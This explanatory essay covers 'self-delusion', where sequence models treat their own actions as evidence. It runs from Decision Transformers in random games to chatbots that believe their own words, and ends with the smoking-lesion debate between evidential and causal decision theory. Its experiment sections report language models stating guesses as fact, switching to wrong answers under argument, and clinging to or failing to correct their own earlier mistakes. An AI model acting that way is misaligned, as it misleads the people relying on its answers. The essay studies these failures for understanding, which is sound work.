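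Out of 600 recorded games, 200 use the safe action and get 1, and 100 get 1 from the gamble. A model that receives a request for a reward of 1 therefore gambles one time in three, and averages

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although the safe action would have guaranteed the 1. More records of the same kind would not change these proportions.

Suppose a coin toss before the game decides whether the gamble would pay. The coin is favourable in half of all recorded games, but in two thirds of those that ended with a reward of 1. Giving the model a reward of 1 as its goal can't affect the coin, yet the model chooses as if the coin were favourable two times in three. Ortega and colleagues explain this as another case of self-delusion. Choosing a goal is an action, so a model that treats the goal as an observation gets false information about the hidden fact, here the coin.

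Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably deliver a result only if conditioning on that result does not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded games into groups that reflect how the player acted but carry no information about luck. It trains a second network to predict the environment's next response and penalises groupings that improve the prediction. ESPER then labels each game with its group's average reward, and the model learns to act on requests for an average. In the gambling game, a request for 1 would then lead to the safe action.

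In tests by Paster and colleagues, an ordinary Decision Transformer averaged at best −0.02 in the gambling game, while ESPER reached the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer's best success rate was 57 percent and ESPER's was 81 percent. The Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded moves than with 250,000. The tests also included Connect Four, against an opponent who sometimes fails to defend the rightmost column. The recorded games included many quick wins from stacking pieces there, which works only if the opponent fails to block. ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1. The paper gives conflicting figures for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text.

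### When the request matches the aim

These failures are consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. In the gambling game, success means getting the requested reward of exactly 1. The random player got a 1 in half of the games and the model gets it in five sixths, so the model did improve by that standard. But the average reward also depends on how much the gamble loses when it fails, which this definition of success leaves out.

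Russo uses an example with 100 arms to show that the reward threshold for success matters. One arm reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 and often pay close to 0 or close to 1. With a moderately high threshold, conditioning on success picks out the reliable arm very effectively. With a threshold near the top of the range, conditioning favours the erratic arms, which reach it more often, and the average reward falls. To avoid this, Russo scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and labels each game a success with a probability equal to its reward. Conditioning on these labels improves the average reward.

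Retraining helps in the gambling game too. Each time the model is retrained only on its own games with a reward of 1, the odds of it choosing the safe action over the gamble double, because the gamble earns that reward half as often as the safe action. The average reward rises from −0.17 to 0.30 after one retraining and to 0.61 after the next.

This depends on holding the request fixed and learning only from games that met it. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) studied methods that train one model to meet many different requests, including Online Decision Transformers, which keep learning from their own games. These methods label each game with the result it reached, regardless of what the model was asked for. A game in which the model was asked for a different result but got a reward of 1 by luck then becomes an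 example of how to get 1.

Štrupl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such methods come close to optimal behaviour if the environment is nearly deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation almost always has the same effect. Earlier work had shown that in random environments the updates may neither improve the policy steadily nor converge to the best one. Štrupl and colleagues add that a tiny change in the environment's randomness can change performance abruptly.

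The basic method still has this restriction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists a near-deterministic environment among the requirements for finding an optimal policy by conditioning on rewards. Newer variants change the labels, as ESPER did. For example, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels the recorded games before training a Decision Transformer for games that involve both chance and an opponent.

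## Chatbots: does a language model believe what it has just said?

A chatbot's actions and observations are both text, whereas in the box game and the bandit they were different kinds of thing, such as opening a box and seeing a frog. The chatbot's model predicts how a single running text continues, and that text includes the model's own earlier output.

Ortega and colleagues begin their report with an imagined conversation with a fast-food AI. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the AI answers cheeseburgers. The customer objects that it's tacos, and the AI switches to tacos. When the customer asks again, the AI goes back to cheeseburgers, and a second correction works no better. Ortega and colleagues attribute the mix-up to the AI treating its own sentences as ordinary evidence, as if someone who had seen the menu had written them.

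Suppose the restaurant sells only one dish, and the model starts with a 70 percent probability that it is cheeseburgers and 30 percent that it is tacos. The model learned from conversations in which people named the right dish nine times in ten, so each statement naming a dish multiplies the odds of that dish by 9.

| | Probability of cheeseburgers, own words as evidence | Probability of cheeseburgers, own words as interventions |
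|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% |
| The model writes "cheeseburgers" | 95% | 70% |
| The customer writes "tacos" | 70% | 21% |
| The model writes "tacos" | 21% | 21% |

For the deluded model, the customer's correction just cancels the model's own first sentence, even though only the customer has seen the menu. Its probability for cheeseburgers falls back to 70 percent, and if it follows its probabilities, it will insist on cheeseburgers 66 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a model that treats its sentence as an intervention. If it does insist, its probability returns to 95 percent, where it was before the customer objected.

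However, the imagined AI accepts the correction, and from then on the two columns agree because its sentence for tacos cancels its sentence for cheeseburgers. This calculation gives it little reason to go back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. Copying might explain why it went back, since "cheeseburgers" came right after the question the last time it appeared in the text. A chatbot that resists correction by someone who can see the menu would be a clearer sign of self-delusion.

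### Striking out the model's own words

Ortega and colleagues write the correction for a conversation of four words. The user supplies x₁ and x₃, the model supplies x₂, and the task is to predict x₄. Here θ stands for whatever the people in the training text knew, wanted or felt that the text itself doesn't show. If people had written the first three words, the posterior would be

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ)

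Because the model wrote x₂, the factor for that word should drop out:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ)

This is the statistician's correction applied to words instead of numbers. The model's word remains in the factor for x₃ because a reply often makes sense only together with what it answers. If the customer writes just "no", the model needs its own earlier sentence to learn that the dish isn't cheeseburgers.

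Like the runners' networks, a language model has no such factor to remove. Ortega and colleagues note that nobody knows what θ consists of in ordinary text, so engineers train a network to output P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) directly. Treating x₂ as evidence does little harm if the rest of the conversation determines θ, as when the customer pastes in the menu.

### One word, two symbols

The network therefore has to learn the distinction from its training data. Ortega and colleagues advise treating an item and its intervened version as different symbols. Here, "tacos" from the customer and "tacos" from the model would be separate entries in the vocabulary, so the network could learn to respond to each differently. It would need training on both versions of every word, because nobody can tell in advance who will write which part of a conversation.

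Chat software already puts a special marker before each turn, one kind for the user and another for the assistant, so a network can identify whose turn each word belongs to. These markers are like the column that Pearl's method adds to the records to show who made each choice.

What the network learns from the marker depends on who wrote the assistant's turns in its training data. The model is first pretrained to predict a huge body of general text. In post-training, engineers turn it into an assistant, often starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to predict example answers to users' requests. If the people who wrote those answers had the menu in front of them, a statement in the assistant's turn was good evidence about the menu. A network that learned this correctly would then treat its own guesses as good evidence too. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the assistant's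 turns itself and then receives a reward. This is better training on this point, because the words after the marker come from a writer with no more information than the model has.

The marker is also easy to misuse. A developer who runs an open model can write the opening words of the assistant's reply, and the model continues from them. Several of the experiments below rely on this technique, called prefilling.

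### Guessing, and then believing the guess

A chatbot that gives a wrong answer with great confidence may be making two separate errors. Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) describes the one it makes while answering. A model that copies people who know more than it does will ask questions or admit ignorance only as often as those people do.

Suppose the training text contains many shop assistants telling customers when their shop closes. The assistants know the time, so they say "let me check" in only 5 percent of cases. A customer then asks the model about a shop it has no information about, and eight, nine and ten o'clock seem equally likely. The model also offers to check in 5 percent of cases. In the other 95 percent it names a time, and two thirds of those answers are wrong.

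Gao points out that this is equivalent to drawing the missing fact at random from the model's probabilities and then acting as if the model had observed it. Thompson sampling does the same, which was useful in the bandit because every pull produced a payout or a blank to learn from. But a customer who gets a wrong closing time may leave without correcting it, and the model could easily have looked the time up.

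This can happen even when no fact is missing. If a model is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies, it will use a calculator as rarely as they did and make more mistakes. Engineers can try to supply every relevant fact in the prompt, but Gao also warns that if they forget one, the model will guess and nothing will alert them.

The auto-suggestive delusion is believing the guess. Once "nine" is in the text, the model treats it as if a shop assistant had said it, and its probability for nine rises from a third to nearly one. Stating a guess as fact is a separate error, and each can occur without the other. A model might answer "nine" and then, when the customer asks how sure it is, correctly reply that the chance is one in three. Another might write "I'm guessing, but perhaps nine" and a page later plan the customer's evening as if nine were certain. Both errors can make mistakes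 multiply over a long answer, though that has other causes too.

According to Gao, reinforcement learning should discourage guessing because an overconfident model earns less reward on average. This requires a reward that accurately measures what the designers want, which is hard to achieve. A model that guessed less would also have fewer unfounded statements of its own to believe.

### How models respond to their own text

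To discount its own words, a model has to distinguish them from other people's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether models do this. They measured entropy, the uncertainty in a model's probabilities for the next word. Entropy is 0 if one word is certain and 0.69 nats if the probability is split evenly between two words.

Pretraining does not reward a model for recognising its own output, because its predictions never affect the text it reads next, but post-training might. In the experiments, post-trained models' entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per word or word fragment on its own chat replies, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web pages.

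Web pages and chat replies differ in many ways, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also had Llama read its own answers to 20 questions and four other chat models' answers to the same questions. They presented the answers as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and with no chat markers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base model, Llama before post-training, had nearly the same entropy whichever model had written the answers.

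When the researchers tested all five models on one another's answers, each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, which suggests the effect isn't just due to Llama's prose being easy to predict. The effect also persisted when they told every model to write as a pirate or as a scientist.

The gap grew steadily with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. According to the paper's summary, the three-to-fourfold difference holds across size classes, but this doesn't fit the paper's results for the smallest models.

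To see where in training the gap appears, they used OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy from each stage. Its developers followed supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

| Version of OLMo-3 | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without markers |
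|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Less uncertain than on others' text | More uncertain than on others' text |
| After preference optimisation | Less uncertain | Less uncertain |
| After reinforcement learning | Less uncertain, by a wider margin | Less uncertain, and the margin grew most here |

At first the model treated its own text differently only with the marker, but later it did so without one. Asvin G. and Lindsey were surprised that the effect began so early, because supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both use text that the model being trained did not write.

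They traced part of the effect to surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest word was according to the model's own prediction. They took a fixed text, added one word that the model had considered more or less likely, and measured how the entropy changed. With H for the entropy before the word, ΔH for the change and S for the word's surprise, the results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

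The slope a was similar in every case. The constant β was near zero for the base model and for the post-trained model on web pages, but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where entropy fell even when the added word was exactly as surprising as expected. The link between surprise and entropy is causal, since shifting the network's internal activity towards its pattern for high surprise raised the entropy, and shifting it towards the pattern for low surprise lowered it.

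This mechanism would not protect a model from its own guesses. A word that a model draws from its own probabilities is, on average, exactly as surprising as expected, so the model's uncertainty tends to fall afterwards. Low surprise indicates that the text is the kind the model would write, whether or not the writer had seen the menu.

### Plans and facts

Post-trained models also settle on a topic before they write the first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey collected 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every request, the post-trained model chose the same topic far more consistently than the base model. They then made each model begin its answer with words about a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". The entropy of the post-trained model's later predictions was higher after the open request than after a request to describe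 haggis, as one would expect if the words clashed with a topic it had already chosen. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the caption and the argument support the direction given here.) The base model showed the reverse pattern.

The model could also report such interference. Asvin G. and Lindsey told it to answer a question and then judge whether someone else had written the start of its reply. They could change the verdict by swapping the network's stored representation of the question. For example, after they replaced an open question with one about haggis, the model could report tampering that had never happened. The swap worked even after the reply was complete, so the model must compare the question with the reply only when it has to give a verdict. This comparison did not use the surprise signal, so a model's statement about who wrote a text is poor evidence of how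 it uses that text in its predictions.

A model must recognise its own words for the remedy to work, but the fall in uncertainty that comes with recognition can be justified or delusional. If a model has settled on haggis and begins "Haggis is", it is right to be almost certain that the rest of the answer will be about haggis, because its plan produced those words. This corresponds to an agent in the box game that can see where the prize is, for which conditioning and intervening give the same result. If the model guesses a shop's closing time, however, the time it wrote is not evidence of the real one, because the shop's hours had no influence on the guess.

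Entropy can't separate these cases, because it measures the model's uncertainty about its own next word. The model's forecasts of that word are always right, since the program draws the word from the forecast. After guessing nine, a model will go on writing as if the shop closed at nine, so low entropy is correct there whether or not the model is deluded. A deluded model goes wrong in its forecasts of what others will write, such as a customer's reply or a web page. If it looks up the shop, the page will list nine only a third of the time. A direct test would let the model guess, then measure the probability it gives to "nine" on that page before it sees the result. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not run such a test. They also used simple questions and models well behind the leading ones, and they note that they did not examine agents, whose own text alternates with search results and files.

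Post-training may do little to correct these forecasts because, as Asvin G. and Lindsey point out, it typically trains only the assistant's output. Unlike counterfactual teaching, this doesn't penalize wrong forecasts of what comes back. A chatbot could learn to look up closing times and still expect the page to confirm its guess.

### The same claim from different speakers

Other experiments keep a claim the same and change only who appears to have made it. If a model ignored authorship, this would make no difference. If it applied the remedy, it would give its own claims less weight than claims from others.

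In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions. Each time a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. The argument was anonymous in one version, while in the other a note said that the model had produced it in an earlier session when answering the same question.

| Model | Switched to a wrong answer, anonymous argument | Switched, argument credited to the model |
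|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

All seven models switched more often when the argument was presented as their own, by 7.1 percentage points on average. It can be reasonable for a model that usually gets such questions right to give weight to its earlier reasoning, and the model couldn't tell that the researchers had instructed it to defend a wrong answer. But the same model had also just given the correct answer, so the note was no good reason to prefer the earlier one.

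A simpler experiment avoids this complication by giving the model no new information. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was only 0.001 above the correct level on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was visible, the model's confidence was 0.210 too high, and it never changed its answer.

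Since the model had drawn that answer from its own probabilities, seeing it again gave it no evidence about the city. The boost disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answer more often when they could see it.

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was simply copying the displayed answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong answer as its own. The model changed that answer in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent when the displayed answer was its real one. A model's own words therefore influence it less when the question makes the answer obvious, as with the menu pasted into the chat.

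In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used the turn markers to change who appeared to have written a mistake. The same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. On average, 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering reached the right answer 64.5 percent less often when the mistake was in their own turn. The models could correct the mistake, since they did so when it came from the user.

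The design changes more than who made the mistake, because a model answers a user's mistake in a new turn but has to interrupt itself to correct its own. Tsui therefore draws conclusions about conversational role, not authorship. Tsui also inserted these mistakes, so the figure does not measure how often models miss the ones they actually make. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

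In all three experiments, models gave more weight to a claim when it appeared to be their own. Self-delusion alone would not produce this, because a deluded model gives its own sentence the same weight as one from an informed stranger. These models do distinguish their own claims from others', as the remedy requires, but they should give their own claims less weight, not more.

One explanation is that the network treats the marker as a sign of a reliable writer. In five common sets of fine-tuning examples, Tsui found that the typical answer contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. A network trained on such answers could learn that statements in the assistant's turn are true. Or it could learn only that assistants don't interrupt themselves, and might still give the correct answer a high probability without writing it. Adding the word "Wait" after the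 mistake reduced the shortfall by 89.3 percent without any training, which gives the second reading some support. Models trained to reason at length, whose training data contain many such corrections, had a small shortfall or none.

Another approach is to remove the model's words from the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on their past replies, so errors and habits of style carry over into later turns. In one example, a model wrote correct code only after the researchers had deleted its previous answer. But deletion removes more than the formula requires. The factor for x₂ should be dropped, but the factor for x₃ still depends on x₂, since a request to "make the second paragraph shorter" makes no sense without the paragraph. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to decide when a model should see its earlier replies.

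### When the guess becomes training data

The mistaken evidence discussed so far lasts only as long as the conversation. Ortega and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a model generates a great deal of text that ends up in a collection such as a web archive. When the model learns from that collection again, it treats its own earlier guesses as data.

Suppose ten web pages by people who have visited the restaurant correctly name tacos. A model that gives cheeseburgers a 70 percent probability writes another 1,000 pages, about 700 of which name cheeseburgers. If a new model is trained on all 1,010 pages, about 69 percent of its training pages will name cheeseburgers, though the ten human pages alone would have taught it the truth. Retraining on its own attempts improved the padlock model's forecasts because the lock supplied true results, but nothing supplies true results for the pages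 the restaurant model writes.

Esanu (2024), in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, suggests that a model that mistakes its own actions for observations could drift away from the world into a kind of solipsism, with a private language "in a weak sense". Such drift would last only if the model were retrained on its own output, because an ordinary conversation does not change the network.

Model-written text is also weaker evidence than human text about what comes next. People usually choose a word with some idea of what they will write after it, whereas a model's next word depends only on the text so far. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a model replace 32 words or word fragments in the middle of a human text. The human text that followed became harder to predict than before. The surprisal of its first word rose by 8.7 nats when the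 model sampled freely and by 9.6 when it always chose the most likely word, but by only 6.4 when the replacement words were random. Fluent text makes a particular continuation more likely, and the original text did not match it.

They also tested two ways of limiting the damage when such words enter the training data. A language model replaced about a tenth of the words, one at a time, with plausible alternatives, and the researchers knew which ones. Not training the new model to predict the replaced words recovered none of the lost accuracy, because the model still used those words as evidence about what came next. Flagging each replaced word in the input recovered about 40 percent. The flag works much like Ortega and colleagues' separate symbols, since it lets a network learn one meaning for words that people chose and another for words that a model substituted. Text on the open web doesn't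 come with these flags.

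## The smoking lesion: the same distinction in decision theory

Decision theorists, who study how to choose when results are uncertain, have also long asked whether a person's own action is evidence about a hidden fact. In one standard puzzle, the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless. Smokers still get lung cancer more often than other people, because a gene (a lesion, in some versions) gives many of its carriers a taste for smoking and also causes cancer. Someone who would enjoy smoking, and doesn't know whether they have the gene, has to decide whether to smoke.

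The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested something like this about real smokers, but he was wrong. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) find the story confusing for that reason, so in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* they replace it with one about a parasite that makes people fond of cats.

The causal graph has the same shape as the barometer's:

smoking ← gene → cancer

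Suppose 20 percent of people have the gene. Of those who have it, 80 percent smoke and 90 percent get cancer. Of those who don't, 20 percent smoke and 10 percent get cancer. Half of all smokers then have the gene, since

P(gene | smoke) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

and so

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50

Only 6 percent of people who abstain have the gene, and P(cancer | abstain) is 0.15. But if someone picked people at random and made them smoke, 20 percent of them would have the gene, as in the whole population:

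P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

Making them abstain would give 0.26 as well.

### Two rules for choosing

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells people to choose the act that would be the best news to learn they had performed. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells them to choose the act that would bring about the best results. Both score an act by its expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. With u for utility, the scores are

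EDT: Σ P(o | a) × u(a, o)

CDT: Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(a, o)

Each sum runs over the outcomes o. Everitt and colleagues write out the probabilities to show where the theories differ:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ)

These sums run over the possible values of the hidden fact θ. EDT weights each value by its probability given the act, and CDT weights it by its probability before the act.

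Let the pleasure of smoking be worth 10 and let cancer cost 100.

| | EDT's score | CDT's score |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 − 50 = −40 | 10 − 26 = −16 |
| Abstain | −15 | −26 |

EDT recommends abstaining, and would recommend smoking only if the pleasure were worth more than about 35. CDT recommends smoking no matter how small the pleasure is, because abstaining can't remove the gene. Most people who discuss the puzzle side with CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the principle behind CDT, that a good decision aims "for the good and not just signs of the good".

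CDT's use of P(θ) is safe only if the act has no effect on θ. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* give the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student draws a table with "will pass" and "won't pass" as the possible states, and sees that not studying is more fun in either case. The table is useless because studying affects whether the student passes. The box game with the stagehand had the same problem, because the choice of box decided where the prize went.

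### The population as the expert

The puzzle maps onto the two-box game almost line by line.

| | Two boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact θ | Which box holds the prize | Whether the person has the gene |
| Source of the records | The expert | The population |
| Action | Opening box 1 | Smoking |
| Outcome | Prize or frog | Cancer or no cancer |
| P(θ) before the action | 0.5 | 0.2 |
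| P(θ given the action) | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(θ given do(action)) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The smokers have no expertise, and none of them need to know that the gene exists. But the records only have to come from people whose choices depended on θ, whether through knowledge or appetite. Smoking also has no effect on cancer, whereas opening a box affects what one gets. The formulas cover both cases.

The match raises the question of whether the population's figures apply to someone who decides by calculating. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) models each person's act as the result of their decision theory and their beliefs. If the gene affects neither, it can't affect what a follower of EDT or CDT does, so it can influence smoking only if some people follow neither theory.

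Now suppose a government persuades everyone to follow EDT using the old statistics. Carriers and non-carriers alike abstain, and each expects a 15 percent chance of cancer. But 26 percent of them get it, because abstaining is no longer correlated with the gene. The model that picked a box and predicted the prize was wrong for the same reason.

Sjölander compares the theories with a test of this kind, asking what the average utility would be if everyone followed a given one. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if people's beliefs are correct and a theory affects their utility only through the act it recommends. With the numbers above, the average is −16 under CDT and −26 under EDT.

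### Are choices interventions?

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that much of the debate between the two camps is misplaced. In their view, both camps can use the same formula for expected utility, and the dispute is about whether to condition on an event or on an action to bring that event about. A person who regards smoking as something that will happen to them, like any other fact about them, should use 0.50, while a person who regards it as an intervention should use 0.26. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends their proposal to stranger situations, including ones with crystal balls and time travellers.

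This reading would make CDT the decision-theoretic counterpart of the remedy for self-delusion. The online essay *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems with the reading.

One difficulty is that an intervention, in the technical sense, needs a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes, and there may be no such cause. If a person's genes and upbringing fully determine whether they smoke, no independent cause remains. Yet the person still faces a decision, and so does a robot whose program fixes everything it does.

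Another is that the independent cause may not be under the person's control. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the muscles sometimes make a person light a cigarette. These count as interventions because they have nothing to do with the gene, but it would be odd to decide whether to smoke by asking what would follow from a twitch.

Neither problem matters much for the imitators. When a program draws a model's action at random, the random number is the kind of independent cause that the definition requires. The model can't control that number, but it doesn't need to, because it uses the do-operator to learn from an action, not to decide whether to take it.

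The last problem, which the essay credits to the philosopher Reuben Stern, concerns people who are unsure how common things are. Suppose someone is certain that free choices to smoke are independent of cancer, but is torn between two hypotheses about the rates. On one, both have a probability of 90 percent, and on the other, both have a probability of 10 percent. At even odds, the person's chance of cancer is 50 percent. A free choice to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability to 90 percent. The chance of cancer becomes

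0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

So the correlation is back, although the person conditioned on an intervention and believes in no causal link. Stern's repair is to keep the weights of the causal hypotheses at the values they had before the act. With K for a hypothesis, the score of an act is then

Σ P(K) × Σ P(o | do(a), K) × u(a, o)

In the example, this puts the chance of cancer at 50 percent for either act.

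The essay argues that this repair makes the do-operator unnecessary. If "I have the gene" and "I don't" are two causal hypotheses with weights 0.2 and 0.8, the chance of cancer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for either act, using only ordinary conditioning inside each hypothesis. This is more or less the version of CDT that the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s. It is causal because the act doesn't change the weights.

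### Before the act and after it

The parallel with imitators is close mathematically, but the agents choose their actions differently. A decision theory ranks acts by their utility before the agent acts. The imitator draws its action from its forecast of the expert, without a utility function or a ranking. Its error comes afterwards, when it treats that action as evidence and updates on it.

In the two-box game, EDT and CDT both rate the two boxes equally. An agent using EDT and the expert's records expects the prize from either box, while an agent using CDT gives each box an even chance of holding it. The theories differ only on what to expect next, and so on whether to sell the unopened box for 7.

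The smoker can also make a mistake after the act, even when following CDT. CDT specifies which probabilities to use when comparing acts, and its defenders needn't deny that acts are evidence. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) explains that the two theories share an account of the evidence but differ on whether it should count in the choice. When Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to sequences of actions, the CDT agent intervened on its next action but treated all its past ones as evidence about the hidden state.

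Suppose such an agent has just smoked, and an insurer offers it a policy that costs 40 and pays 100 if it gets cancer. Conditioning on having smoked, the agent estimates a 50 percent chance of cancer, so it buys. This would be a good purchase if the gene had influenced its choice as it does other people's. But if the agent smoked because CDT recommended smoking, which CDT would have done with or without the gene, the chance is still 26 percent and the agent has overpaid by 14. Its choice to smoke was sound, but its belief about its cancer risk was deluded. Everitt and colleagues set such mistakes aside by assuming that the agent's model of itself is accurate in the ways that matter.

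EDT has a problem before the act that does resemble the imitator's. In Everitt and colleagues' version with the parasite, the agent first decides whether to pay a doctor, who can test for the parasite and safely remove it. Later it may meet a kitten, which it can pet. Infected people are more likely to pet kittens. There are two natural ways to apply EDT here, and they give different advice:

| Agent | Sees the doctor? | Pets the kitten? |
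|---|---|---|
| EDT, conditioning on the next action | Yes | No |
| EDT, conditioning on its whole plan | No | No |
| CDT | Yes | Yes |

The agent that conditions on its whole plan notes that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign of good health, and doesn't pay for a doctor. The deluded agent in the two-box game declined to pay to learn the prize's location for a similar reason, but it relied on a choice it had already made, while this agent relies on a choice it may never have to make.

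### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT accept that smoking is the right choice and argue that EDT also recommends it to anyone who knows their own beliefs and desires. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this argument, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. The "tickle" is a sign, such as a craving, that a person notices before acting.

Eells assumed that the gene can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving them beliefs and desires that make smoking look best. Write T for a full description of those beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. If the gene works only through T, then among people with the same T, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to smoke:

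P(smoke | T, gene) = P(smoke | T, no gene)

Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so among people with the same T, smokers and abstainers are equally likely to be carriers:

P(gene | T, smoke) = P(gene | T, abstain)

A person who knows T therefore learns nothing more about the gene by smoking.

Suppose T is a craving in a population of 2,000 people, and that 87.5 percent of carriers and 12.5 percent of other people have it. Suppose also that 90 percent of people with the craving smoke, as do 10 percent of those without it. The smoking rates are then the same as before, 80 percent for carriers and 20 percent for everyone else.

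| Craving | Choice | People | Carriers | Share with the gene | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smoke | 495 | 315 | 64% | 61% |
| Yes | Abstain | 55 | 35 | 64% | 61% |
| No | Smoke | 145 | 5 | 3% | 13% |
| No | Abstain | 1,305 | 45 | 3% | 13% |

The craving is bad news, but the act adds nothing to it. For a person with the craving, EDT scores smoking at 10 − 61 = −51 and abstaining at −61, so it recommends smoking. CDT gives the same two scores, provided it also starts from what the person knows about the craving. In the causal graph, the craving sits between the gene and the choice:

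choice ← craving ← gene → cancer

Noticing it blocks the back-door path, even though the gene stays hidden.

### A model that knows how it chose

A similar argument applies to models. As in the bandit example, conditioning gives the same answer as intervening when an agent chose without access to θ and describes its own choice correctly. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends a general thesis of this kind, that the probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities.

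So an agent can follow EDT and treat its own acts as evidence without being deluded. In the two-box game, an EDT agent that knows a random draw picked its box puts the chance of the prize at 50 percent and sells for 7. In the smoking lesion, an EDT agent that knows it would reason the same way with or without the gene puts the chance of cancer at 26 percent whether or not it smokes. It scores smoking at −16 and abstaining at −26, so it smokes.

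The delusion comes from an agent applying the expert's statistics to itself, which is a mistake in the probabilities that both theories take as input. Showing that an imitator shouldn't treat its own actions as the expert's therefore doesn't refute EDT. Refuting it would require a case where EDT gives bad advice even though its conditional probabilities are true of the agent using them.

Sjölander makes a related point, arguing that the usual formulas describe averages over a population, while a person cares about their own utility. For one particular person, whose genes and circumstances are all fixed, an act leads to the same result whether they choose it or someone imposes it. So if they knew their own case completely, they would predict the same result from seeing themselves act as from being made to act. The theories can differ only when people fill gaps in their self-knowledge with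 facts about others.

A sequence model has one advantage over a person. Its choice depends only on its weights, the history in its input and a random draw, so the history has the same role as the craving. Given the history, the model's own draw gives no further evidence about θ. But a network trained only on an expert's recordings can't use this advantage, because nothing in its input marks the draws as its own.

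### Replies to the defence

The tickle defence depends on the gene having no other route to the act. Eells himself assumed that it doesn't noticeably change how a person gets from beliefs and desires to a decision. A small leak is enough to undo the result. Suppose that among people with the craving, 92 percent of carriers smoke and 86 percent of non-carriers do, perhaps because the gene also weakens the will. Of the 550 people with the craving, 350 are carriers, so

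P(gene | craving, smoke) = 322/494 = 0.65

P(gene | craving, abstain) = 28/56 = 0.50

The chance of cancer is 62 percent given smoking and 50 percent given abstaining. This 12-point difference outweighs the pleasure of smoking, so EDT again recommends abstaining.

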